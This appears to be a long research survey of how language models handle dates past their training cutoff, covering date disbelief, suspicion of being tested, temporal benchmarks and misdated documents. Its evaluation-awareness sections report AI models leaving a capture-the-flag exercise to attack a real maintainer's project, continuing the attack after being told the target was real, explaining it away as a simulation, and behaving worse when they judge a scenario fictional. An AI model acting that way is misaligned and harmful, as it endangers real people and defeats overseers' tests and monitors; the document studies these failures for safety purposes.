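0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9) = 0.05 ÷ 0.0509 ≈ 98%

If the model allows for its time in service, it might expect post-cutoff dates in 80% of real conversations. The same date then lowers its suspicion:

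0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.05 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 6%

On these numbers, the date is slight evidence of real use. That seems plausible, because test authors can reuse scenarios they wrote years ago, while users mostly ask about the present.

### What Gemini's users saw

Two people who used Gemini 3 for ordinary tasks have published examples of the problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post from November 2025, describes the model editing a nonfiction newsletter as if it were fiction. This could do harm even if the edits improved the prose, because an editor who thinks a newsletter is fiction has no reason to check its facts.

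The other user asked Gemini about current events in February 2026 and read its reasoning. When asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated news pages from 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. It also took the names of newly released language models for speculation. When asked about a podcast episode the vice president had hosted from the White House, Gemini concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. It counted the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

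Gemini did not always conclude that it was being tested. When asked about the year's most surprising events, it also considered a wrong system clock, a fictional setting and a request for predictions. The user found that it spent a lot of reasoning on the hypothetical but nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so someone who read only the answers might never have noticed that reasoning.

These reports show that doubt about the date and suspicion of a test can occur together in ordinary use, but like the published arguments with ChatGPT, they don't show how often. They also don't show which comes first, since a model that already suspects a test may look for evidence and find it in the date. The small effect of the simulation prompts in Google DeepMind's training experiments is some evidence against suspicion coming first, but the team didn't measure whether the answers about dates made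 Gemini suspect tests more often.

The reasoning that users see may also differ from the model's own, because chatbots often display a summary written by another model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found refusals to continue in 15% to 45% of summarised transcripts, depending on the model. They think the summarising model produced these refusals.

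### How often is the date the reason?

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a rare count of how often a model cites the date. In July 2026, AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of text. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. No real-world harm resulted, according to the paper.

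The researchers later asked Mythos 5 many times whether that person, the project's maintainer, was real. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated and counted how often each appeared. One argument, that the date was 2026, appeared in 12% of answers. The model called the timestamps "future-dated", although it had been in service since June 2026. In about 1% of answers, it argued that agreement among several websites on 2026 dates was a sign of an elaborate fake. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this is backwards, because a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

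Mythos 5 cited other evidence far more often than the date. In 90% of answers, it noted that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, and in 83% that the maintainer's profile mentioned such tools, though many real programmers use them. The date was a minor argument in this case, and it may not have influenced the conclusion at all, since a model can pick arguments to fit a conclusion it has already reached.

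A direct experiment would take real conversations, change only the date, and count how often the model suspected a test. No published study appears to have done this, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run. It should include dates before the training cutoff, shortly after it, and a year or two later, because a model might accept dates in the first few months after the cutoff but doubt later ones.

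### What else makes models suspect a test?

Researchers have mostly studied cues to testing that concern the form of a task. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models' judgments of whether a scenario was authentic correlated strongly with people's. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises their results, listing specialist testing vocabulary, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal conversation among the signs of a test. A request to summarise a pasted news article has none of these signs, so if a model suspects a test there, the article's content or date is a more likely cause.

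*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) varied one cue at a time, in English and five Indian languages, by placing a short note before otherwise identical prompts. The notes stated, for example, that the company was logging responses to improve its service or that a safety team would score the conversation, and a control version had no note. Explicitly stating that the conversation was a safety test raised the refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points, averaged over four models. None of the notes contained a date, but the same design would work well for testing dates.

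In most experiments, models seldom mention suspecting that they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of cases under every condition. The average was 2.7% when a cue came in the user's message and 0.9% when it came from a tool. Gemini's distrust of search results, which also come from tools, therefore looks unusual, although the cues in that study concerned preferences rather than dates.

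A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models pairs of prompts, one saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the difference in activations to build a score, then applied it to real user conversations and benchmark questions. Given one random conversation and one random question, the score at each model's best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of suspicion, and the score hardly predicted which answers would show it. Part of the score may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read much like ordinary chat.

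Heidari and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, in which Google DeepMind found no date disbelief after SFT. The internal signal was present after pretraining and became clearer after SFT. The 32-billion-parameter version showed at least a weak sign of suspicion in 3.4% of answers after SFT and 6.1% after its final training stage. The two studies used different prompts, but together they suggest that a model can suspect a test without doubting the date. Gemini's guesses about satire and forecasts show that a model can also doubt the date without concluding that it is being tested.

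### Does the belief change what a model does?

The 13.8-point rise in refusals suggests that it does, but the model can also infer from a note announcing a safety review how the reviewers want it to behave. Researchers can also suppress the belief inside the model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) searched QwQ-32B and versions of Olmo 3 for neurons (single numbers among the model's activations) that changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values, the share of answers mentioning a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%.

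In QwQ-32B, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. This is weak evidence that the model had refused because it suspected a test, since refusals also fell in answers that had never mentioned one, and the stated suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. When Feng and colleagues preserved a component of the neurons' output that promotes refusal directly, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of tests stayed rare. The intervention was meant to remove the model's belief that it was being tested, but it also removed some of the model's caution.

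The same problem could affect a finding in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus, the testing report published with the model. According to Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware*, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested, and more when researchers altered its activations to suppress such statements. Altering the activations might have directly made Claude less cautious.

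Google DeepMind found a different pattern in Gemini. It used three sets of invented situations, including office tasks that conflict with ethics, a number-guessing game in which the model could cheat, and a blackmail scenario. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly called the situation contrived as it did overall. The rate depended on what kind of contrived situation it thought it was in:

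| What Gemini thought the situation was | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to make it break its rules | fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | more |
| A simulation, story or roleplay | more |

These are correlations, and the team has no direct evidence that the belief caused the behaviour. The pattern is still relevant to models that doubt the date, because a model that takes the present for fiction falls in the last row. In its reasoning about the 2026 news, Gemini considered both that its abilities were being tested and that the world was imaginary, and neither is an obvious reason to behave better. Summarising an article as if it were fiction does little harm, but the same assumption could matter a great deal if the model could send emails or delete files.

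### What happened when AISI told a model its target was real?

AISI replayed the July incident to test whether correcting a false belief would change the model's conduct. When a job is too long for a model's context window, the model continues from a summary of its past work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, saying that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued the task while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so that nobody could be harmed. In separate runs, the researchers asked it about the situation.

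After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack reduced this to 3 of 25. The prohibition thus had a much larger effect than information about whether the target was real. Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause real harm.

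Mythos 5 may have recognised that the replay was a simulation, but it considered in only 9% of these runs whether its tool results were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning the model favoured conclusions that would let it finish its task. All the invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs another model judged that the new evidence counted against that view.

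Anthropic reached a similar view after examining other incidents, in which its models gained access to real systems during exercises. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each tool result in isolation, the model was much more likely to recognise a real system than during the task. Clearer evidence that a system was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behaviour, but unambiguous evidence did make it stop. An internal research model also stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the task from earlier points. So a model's belief that it is being tested can affect what it does, but a model with a strong reason to continue may need overwhelming evidence to give up that belief.

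None of this was an experiment on dates, and a request for a news summary gives the model no comparable reason to prefer a false conclusion. Gemini, for example, gains nothing obvious by deciding that its search results are fake. The lesson for date disbelief is only that a model's claim that the date made it suspect a simulation is weak evidence that the date determined what it did.

### Is it useful for a model to suspect a test?

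Commenters on Gemini's reasoning have joked that it solves AI safety, since a model that always thinks it is in a test will always behave. A model that can never rule out a test might really have a reason to be careful, just as drivers who can't tell which speed cameras are working have a reason to slow down at all of them. Some evidence supports this. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried on with the attack in AISI's replay, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. If a model were equally suspicious everywhere, its behaviour in tests would also be a fair guide to its behaviour in use.

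Developers do much of their safety testing before release, often within months of the model's training cutoff, while users may give it documents from a year or two later. If the model becomes more suspicious of being tested as document dates get further past its cutoff, it will be more suspicious in use than it was during testing, and tests before release won't show how the added suspicion affects its behavior.

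The other view is that suspicion makes tests hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Similarly, AISI couldn't tell how much Anthropic's newer models had really improved, because they attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that their conduct was being tested.

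Some models also misbehaved despite their suspicions. AISI ran eight models through 100 invented exercises and recorded how often they attempted the final step of an attack on someone outside the exercise, and how often they stated in their reasoning that tool results were fabricated. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Attempted the final step |
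|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | under 10% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 10% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was by far the most suspicious model and had the second-highest attack rate of the eight. Its suspicion was correct, so it might act differently on the real internet, but the attacks went outside its instructions even within the simulation. In Anthropic's replication of its own Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

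The argument for suspicion therefore works best for a model that thinks someone is judging its conduct. Doubting the date doesn't reliably make a model think that, and it can make the model think nothing is real. Test designers can also get natural behaviour by making tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios about coding work in an AI company, and none of the four models they tested could reliably tell these from real use. For a model prone to doubting the date, realistic scenarios would need current dates, because real users' documents have them. Those dates might still make the model suspicious, but they would do so in real use as well.

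Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model explains it by saying it is in a simulation, partly because models also say this when they are not in one. They cite OpenAI, which found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. Evaluators have a further reason not to accept this explanation from a model that doubts the date, because the model could give it for any real task that happened long enough after its cutoff.

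## Do models update correctly when shown newer information?

A model that accepts today's date and doesn't suspect a test can still give an outdated answer, even when it has learned a newer fact. It may also change its answer too little or too much after reading a new article. Most of the evidence comes from temporal question-answering benchmarks, which are sets of questions whose answers depend on the date.

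### What do temporal benchmarks measure?

Some benchmarks test whether a model can recall a fact as of a stated date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking what year the Tokyo Olympics were scheduled for as of 2019. The correct answer is 2020, and a model that answers 2021 is using knowledge from after 2019. Other benchmarks ask about the present, so the correct answers change over time. Others supply a document that contradicts what the model learned in training and record which one the model follows.

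*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) uses three versions of a question about who won a music award: one with no date, one with the word "recently", and one that starts with "In 2024". Only the last version has an answer that will never change.

It also matters when the fact changed. *EvoWiki* (2024) calls a fact stable if it has not changed since the model's cutoff, evolved if it has, and uncharted if it is entirely new. The minister's post in the running example is an evolved fact, because the model learned a name that was right in June. The head of a ministry created in September would be uncharted. Only evolved facts test whether a model can replace an outdated answer.

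Benchmarks differ in what they count as an update. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) re-examines two earlier benchmarks that gave conflicting results about how readily models update on facts that vary over time when given a passage. One measured how far the passage shifted the model's probabilities, and the other counted how often the answer changed. A passage that raises the probability of the new answer from 10% to 40% has a large effect by the first measure, but it may not change the answer at all.

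*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early set of 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, others have answers that change over several years or within a year, and the rest contain a false premise that the model must reject. In April 2023, no model without search scored above 32% under strict marking, which rejected any answer containing a false or outdated statement. Adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's score by 49 points. Strict marking also gave no credit for an old answer with a warning that it might be out of date. A model without search results can hardly do better than that, so a low score didn't always mean poor judgment.

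### A map that changed in one day

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests models on this reform with 7,995 questions in Vietnamese. The reform makes a good test because it took effect on one day and official tables give the correct answers. Eleven provinces stayed as they were, and questions about them show whether a model has learned the new map or just assumes that everything has changed.

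Phan and Nguyen ask models questions such as which province contains Hòa Hiệp commune, in Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. The answer was Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu until the end of June 2025. It is now Ho Chi Minh City, which absorbed that province. They ask the questions in three forms: with no addition, with "as of" and a month later than the reorganisation at the start, or with "after the 2025 reorganisation" at the start. They count an answer as correct if it names only Ho Chi Minh City and as outdated if it names only Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. They count answers that name both separately.

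Suppose a model answers Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu to the plain question and Ho Chi Minh City to the other two. Neither addition mentions Ho Chi Minh City, so the model has probably learned about the merger but uses the old provinces unless the question includes a cue to use the new ones. Mentioning the reorganisation does make guessing easier, since it reveals that something changed. MiniMax-M3 rose from 0% to 43% correct when the question mentioned the reorganisation, but reached no more than 8% with the date alone.

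Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing about the reform if it answered at least half of these questions correctly when the question mentioned the reorganisation. Of 67 models, 20 passed, including GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For these 20, the test measures which of two remembered facts they use, not how they handle news from after their cutoff.

### Does a later date make models use the new map?

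When asked the plain question, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of old addresses. The other six did so for 24% to 55%. Starting the question with a date cut purely outdated answers to 19% or less in every model except DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (62%).

However, developers usually put the date in the system prompt, where it had much less effect. Phan and Nguyen compared positions using 80 addresses without the province name, so that a model had to recall the old province rather than copy it from the question. The table shows the share of answers that named only the old province.

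| Where the model saw the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% in ten of twelve models, 31% in Claude Opus 4.7, 19% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70–78% in GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% in GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of …" in the question | 10–86% in seven of eight models, 1% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% in seven of eight models, 31% in Muse-Glimmer |
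| An earlier message or a date tool's result | 69–99% | not comparable |

With reasoning off, GPT-6's rate of outdated answers fell by 74 percentage points when the date was given as "as of" in the question instead of "today is" in the system prompt. Position mattered as well as wording, since moving the same "today is" sentence into the question helped six of eight models.

With reasoning on, giving the date in the question was almost completely effective, but giving it in the system prompt was less reliable. There, Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province first in 90% of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96%, almost always with the old one first, so software that read only the first name would still get the old province. When no date was given, reasoning could make answers worse. For addresses that included the old province, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new one 51%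 of the time without reasoning and 9% with it. In another 42% of its answers with reasoning, it gave the old province first and then the new one.

The models seldom looked up the date themselves. Phan and Nguyen gave six models a tool that returned the current date but did not tell them to call it. With reasoning off, five never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time, so a model can have the current date in its context and not apply it to the question. When reasoning was on and GPT-6-Luna was told to call the tool, its outdated answers fell to 29%.

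### Is the old answer always a mistake?

Someone who enters an address in an abolished district may want to know which province the district used to belong to. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt gives the model the current date, while one in the question indicates which period the user means. On that reading, some of the outdated answers are reasonable responses to an ambiguous question.

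They checked this by asking about wards under their post-reform names, without mentioning an abolished district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, so including the old district had been leading them to give the old province. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. The ambiguity explains much of the result for some models and little for others.

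A date can also cause the opposite error. With either addition to the question, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 put some places that hadn't changed province in a neighbouring one, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by 18 to 21 points. They seem to have treated a later date as a hint that the answer must be different.

Models also knew the main facts of the reform much better than its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could name the successor of all 29 absorbed provinces without help, but they gave the right new ward only 40% to 65% of the time, even when the question mentioned the reform. The wards are harder because someone who knows which provinces merged can work out a town's new province but not the name of its new ward.

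Phan and Nguyen designed the experiments on the date's position after seeing their first results, and ran each only once. They estimate that sets of 80 questions can reliably detect differences of about 20 points or more. GPT-6's 74-point drop is far larger, but small differences between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

Models show the same preference for old answers on other facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha et al., 2026) studied 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new prime minister or chief executive, in four open base models with up to 8 billion parameters. It looked for cases where a model preferred the old name when asked without a date but the new name when the question began with a suitable date. The paper's full definition was met by 4% to 10% of the changes for which the model could produce the new name at all. In those cases, an ordinary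 one-line date prefix restored the new name 61% to 81% of the time. Copying the activations of a single layer from the dated question into the undated one changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases, so the model already contained the newer fact.

The model with the June 2026 cutoff could have the same problem with a minister who took office in May 2026. Its training data may include a little about the new minister and a great deal about the previous one, so it may name the previous one. The user would probably blame the training cutoff, although the model had learned the right answer.

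### What happens when only the document has the news?

A model has no memory of events after its cutoff, so it depends on what it reads about them. Most of the models in these tests readily accept documents about such events. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models that didn't know about the reform. When given a passage from after the reform, the models answered 71% to 98% of the questions correctly.

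*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests models with both true and false documents. For each of 3,629 questions about events, Gemini 3 Flash wrote passages of similar length and style, one supporting the true answer and another supporting an invented one. The tested model may use both the passage and its own knowledge, and should give the answer it believes when they conflict. The table shows how often models adopted the invented answer for events before and after their cutoffs, and how often they answered correctly from a true passage about later events.

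| Model | Adopted a false passage, before cutoff | Adopted a false passage, after cutoff | Correct with a true passage, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34% | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 92% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 93% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 94% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 72% | 72% |

o4-mini and GPT-5.1 resisted many falsehoods about events they could remember and few about later ones. This is the loss of protection that the argument from ignorance predicts. None of these models shows a general tendency to reject recent documents, which fits with date disbelief being a trait of particular models.

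The high figures for false passages don't necessarily show a failure of reasoning, because each model saw one passage with nothing to check it against, and Lai and Huang had deliberately made the true and false versions look alike. Even an ideal reader could not have told them apart, though it could have attributed the claim to the passage or declined to answer. A test of judgment would need to reward those responses and include some real sign that a passage is false, such as a second report that contradicts it.

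### How far should a forecast move?

New information often makes something more or less likely without settling it. If a newspaper reports that a minister has lost a coalition partner's support, a good forecaster raises the probability of a resignation but doesn't assume the minister has resigned.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared such revisions with those of people. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and matched them with news headlines to make 1,613 pairs. The model first estimates a probability, p₀, with the prompt stating the day of the question as today's date. It then estimates pₜ with the headline and a later date. The researchers compare its change with the change in the human forecast, h, over the same period:

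Δp = pₜ − p₀ and Δh = hₜ − h₀

The researchers check whether the model's forecast changes in the same direction as the crowd's, and compare the sizes of the changes using the squared difference (Δp − Δh)², where Δp is the model's change and Δh is the crowd's. They use the crowd's revision as the standard instead of the eventual outcome because a good forecaster can reasonably stay unsure about something that later happens.

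The researchers tested three small DeepSeek reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the models had to give two probabilities, the direction of their updates matched the crowd's only 22% to 35% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model matched the crowd 34% of the time in that format, and 49% when asked only whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The 49% fell to 44% when the researchers also gave it all the earlier headlines.

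Yuan and colleagues conclude that models update too little. The larger reasoning models did favour "not at all" in the direct test, which supports this conclusion, but the squared difference doesn't distinguish moving too little from moving too much. If the crowd moves from 60% to 65%, a model that stays at 60% and one that jumps to 70% have the same squared error, because both are five points off. The models also had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10, which could hardly express a five-point change, so some of the apparent failure to update may come from the scale. The crowd may also have moved because of information that wasn't in the headline.

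Stubbornness can also be detected without comparing a model to a human crowd. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they expected to become more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. If a model's high probabilities tend to rise further and its low ones to fall further, it is updating too little, and if the high ones tend to fall and the low ones to rise, it is overreacting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test to models choosing laboratory experiments and found no stubbornness. The first batch of results seemed to replace most of what the models had believed.

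These two results don't have to conflict, since a measured experimental result is much stronger evidence than a headline. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) examines another kind of overreaction, in which more news makes forecasts less accurate. One of its prompts includes a reminder that articles about a possibility are not evidence that it will happen. Whether models update too little or too much seems to depend on the task and the kind of evidence. Results from models with at most 8 billion parameters are also weak evidence about the large models of late 2026.

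### When the newest version is not the answer

An old version of a law or regulation may still be the right one to use. Suppose a customs duty was 10% from July 2018, 15% from July 2020, and 10% again from July 2023. If a user asks what an importer owed three years after the first rate took effect, the model has to work out that the date is July 2021 and answer 15%. A model that always used the latest document would wrongly answer 10%.

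*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,050 questions on this problem, built from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Tasks include finding the rule in force on a given date, putting amendments in order, and spotting a changed detail in a statement. A panel of three models judges the meaning and dates of most written answers, and a wrong date scores zero if the correct answer contains only one date. One of the judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also among the models tested.

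Nine models answered questions under three conditions: from memory, with clauses retrieved by a search system, and with the full documents behind each question. GPT-5.2 averaged 35% from memory, 57% with retrieved clauses and 68% with the full documents, the highest of any model. The memory scores partly reflect missing knowledge. Sobhani and colleagues chose models whose cutoffs they believed covered the whole collection, but OpenAI gives one of them, gpt-oss-120b, a cutoff of mid-2024.

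Questions with a relative date, like the one about the duty, were especially hard. No model answered more than 12% of them from memory, and even with the full documents the scores ranged from 36% to 68%. The models did worst when the question included a wrong version of the rule, and none scored above 28%.

### Knowing that a fact may have changed

A model may give the wrong name for the minister because it didn't account for the possibility that someone new held the post, because it searched but missed the new name, or because it found the new name but still reasoned from the old one. A benchmark that scores only the final answer can't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies.

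Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested the first ability separately. They collected 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company, and marked the facts that had changed since each model's cutoff. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify these facts from the activations of six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested it on facts that were not in its training data, and only on questions about years after the cutoff, so that the probe could not succeed just by noticing a late year.

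The reported figure is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached between 0.80 and 0.93, while methods based on the model's confidence or on signs that its answer was correct averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Confidence-based methods do poorly because models often give outdated answers with high confidence.

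The probe can't be detecting a particular resignation in November, since the training data contained nothing about it. It could be detecting which posts often get new holders. To check, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the risk of a change from each post's past turnover and the time since the cutoff. On facts with at least one earlier change, that method scored 0.71 and the probe 0.91, so turnover doesn't explain everything the probe detects, and it is unclear what else does.

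In a simulation where software could check only a fifth of the answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the turnover method and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. A chatbot could use such a signal to decide when to search. The models don't seem to use it much. Removing a related direction from Llama 2's activations changed none of its answers, but this evidence is indirect because the probe reads a different direction.

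A model that rejects most statements, accurate or not, can appear to have this ability. In the customs benchmark, the nine models answering from memory rejected 79% of the statements that contained a changed detail, but correctly identified the detail in only 19%. GPT-5.2's published scores imply that it also rejected about three-quarters of the accurate statements, so its rejections are weak evidence that it detected a change.

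### Finding the new value

A model that searches may still not read what it finds. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that it was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim and cited PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

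Such errors were uncommon. On open questions about facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, 93.5% of Luna's answers were correct. But in more than half of its searches, Luna didn't open a page. The researchers then gave Luna and six open model configurations the same fixed search results. Answers based only on the short extracts in the results were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that difference, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt.

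This showed that the models were failing for different reasons. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim about a footballer's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to search, and in none when the page was in the prompt. It could use the new information but had not opened the page that contained it. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B still kept the old club in 8 of 49 cases when the right page was in the prompt, down from 16 when it had to search.

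The researchers examined Qwen3-8B's layers in a harder version of the task, where another line in the prompt named the old club. When the model failed, its later layers at first favoured the new club, but the last few favoured the old one, so the page had affected the model's computation without changing its answer.

Search can also return only part of the text needed to answer a question. In the customs benchmark, GPT-5.2 put 66% of amendment sets in the right order when given the full documents, but only 31% when given retrieved clauses. The search system matched text by meaning without using dates, so it often missed one of the amendments.

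### Using the new value in later reasoning

Repeating a new fact is easier for a model than reasoning from it. After reading that a minister has resigned and been replaced, a model may correctly name the successor but still address a letter to the former minister.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested this with questions that need several facts, such as where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. They found which facts a model lacked and put them in the prompt. An answer passed only if it was correct and the reasoning used all the necessary facts. On questions built from Wikidata, an open database of facts, the smallest Qwen3 model's pass rate rose from 5% to 84%. With the same kind of help, the pass rate of Meta's Llama 3.2 11B rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%.

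Checking the reasoning matters because a model can be right by luck. Asked where the president's spouse was born, it might use the previous president and still answer correctly if both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. A model can also use every fact correctly and fail later. On programming tasks with updated instructions for software libraries, o4-mini's reasoning included all the necessary facts in 77% of cases, but it included them and also produced a working program in only 41% of all cases.

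Irrelevant updates made the task harder for some models. When the prompt contained the missing facts for 500 questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's score fell from 84% to 22%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 71%. A small model could have similar trouble with a search that returns many pages.

More reasoning can also lead a model to reject a new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained models on altered facts, many of them absurd, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. Some models gave the new answer when they replied immediately, but when they reasoned first, they sometimes recalled the new fact, labeled it fictional and went back to the old one. Rejecting the claim about Japan is reasonable, but a model could reject real news in the same way if the news seemed equally implausible.

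## Can a wrong or missing date on a document mislead a model?

A model that accepts new documents too readily can make the opposite error to date disbelief by trusting a document because of its date. But anyone can write a date on a page, and many pages have none. In recent experiments, many models changed their answers when researchers changed only a date label. The effects were largest in open models, and two of the newest commercial models were barely affected.

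### Which date is on the document?

A web page can have several dates. Suppose the search in the running example returns the August profile of the minister, who resigned on 20 November.

| Kind of date | What it records | For the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | when the page first appeared | 10 August 2026 |
| Revision date | when somebody last changed it | 2 September 2026 |
| Collection date | when software fetched this copy | 6 December 2026 |
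| Validity period | when its facts held | until 20 November 2026 |

The user needs to know whether the profile is still accurate, but the page doesn't contain the answer, because nobody knew in August when the minister would resign. The collection date is the newest of the four dates but the least useful for this question, since fetching an old page doesn't update it. It shows only that the copy contains nothing written after software collected it.

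That limit matters when a search tool reuses old copies. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) changed pages on their own websites and asked commercial AI search services about them. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services could keep answering from the old version for between 30 minutes and a day or more, and the answers didn't show the copy's age. If a newspaper corrects a false report of a resignation at noon, a user may still get the false report that evening.

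Publication and revision dates are unreliable too, often without any intent to deceive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that publishers update pages without changing the reported date, and that comments or sidebars add newer material to old articles. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured the effect by limiting Google searches to pages from before a given day. For 71% of 393 forecasting questions, at least one returned page contained major information from after that day. With DuckDuckGo, this happened for 81% of 389 questions.

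Old text can also carry a new date, because some publishers redate it to rank higher in search results. The practice predates today's chatbots, since Google (2019) was already telling publishers not to "artificially freshen" a story without adding significant information.

Many web pages have no usable date. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to date 5,565 pieces of web evidence from a fact-checking dataset. They trusted a date in the web address most, then a publication date in the page's metadata (information meant for software, which readers don't normally see), then vaguer date tags. They could date only 40% of the evidence this way. For another 40%, they had only the time a web archive saved a copy, and for 19% they had nothing. They didn't check a sample of the recovered dates by hand, so some of the dates they recovered from the pages may be wrong.

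### Do models prefer pages that look new?

Search systems often use a language model as a reranker, which sorts the results of an initial search by relevance. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false publication dates change that order.

In one experiment, a model ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The researchers then put an invented date in front of every passage, starting with 1 January 2025 for the passage in last place and going back one year per place to 1 January 1926 for the passage in first. The same model then ranked the dated list. A model that ranked purely by date, newest first, would reverse the original order.

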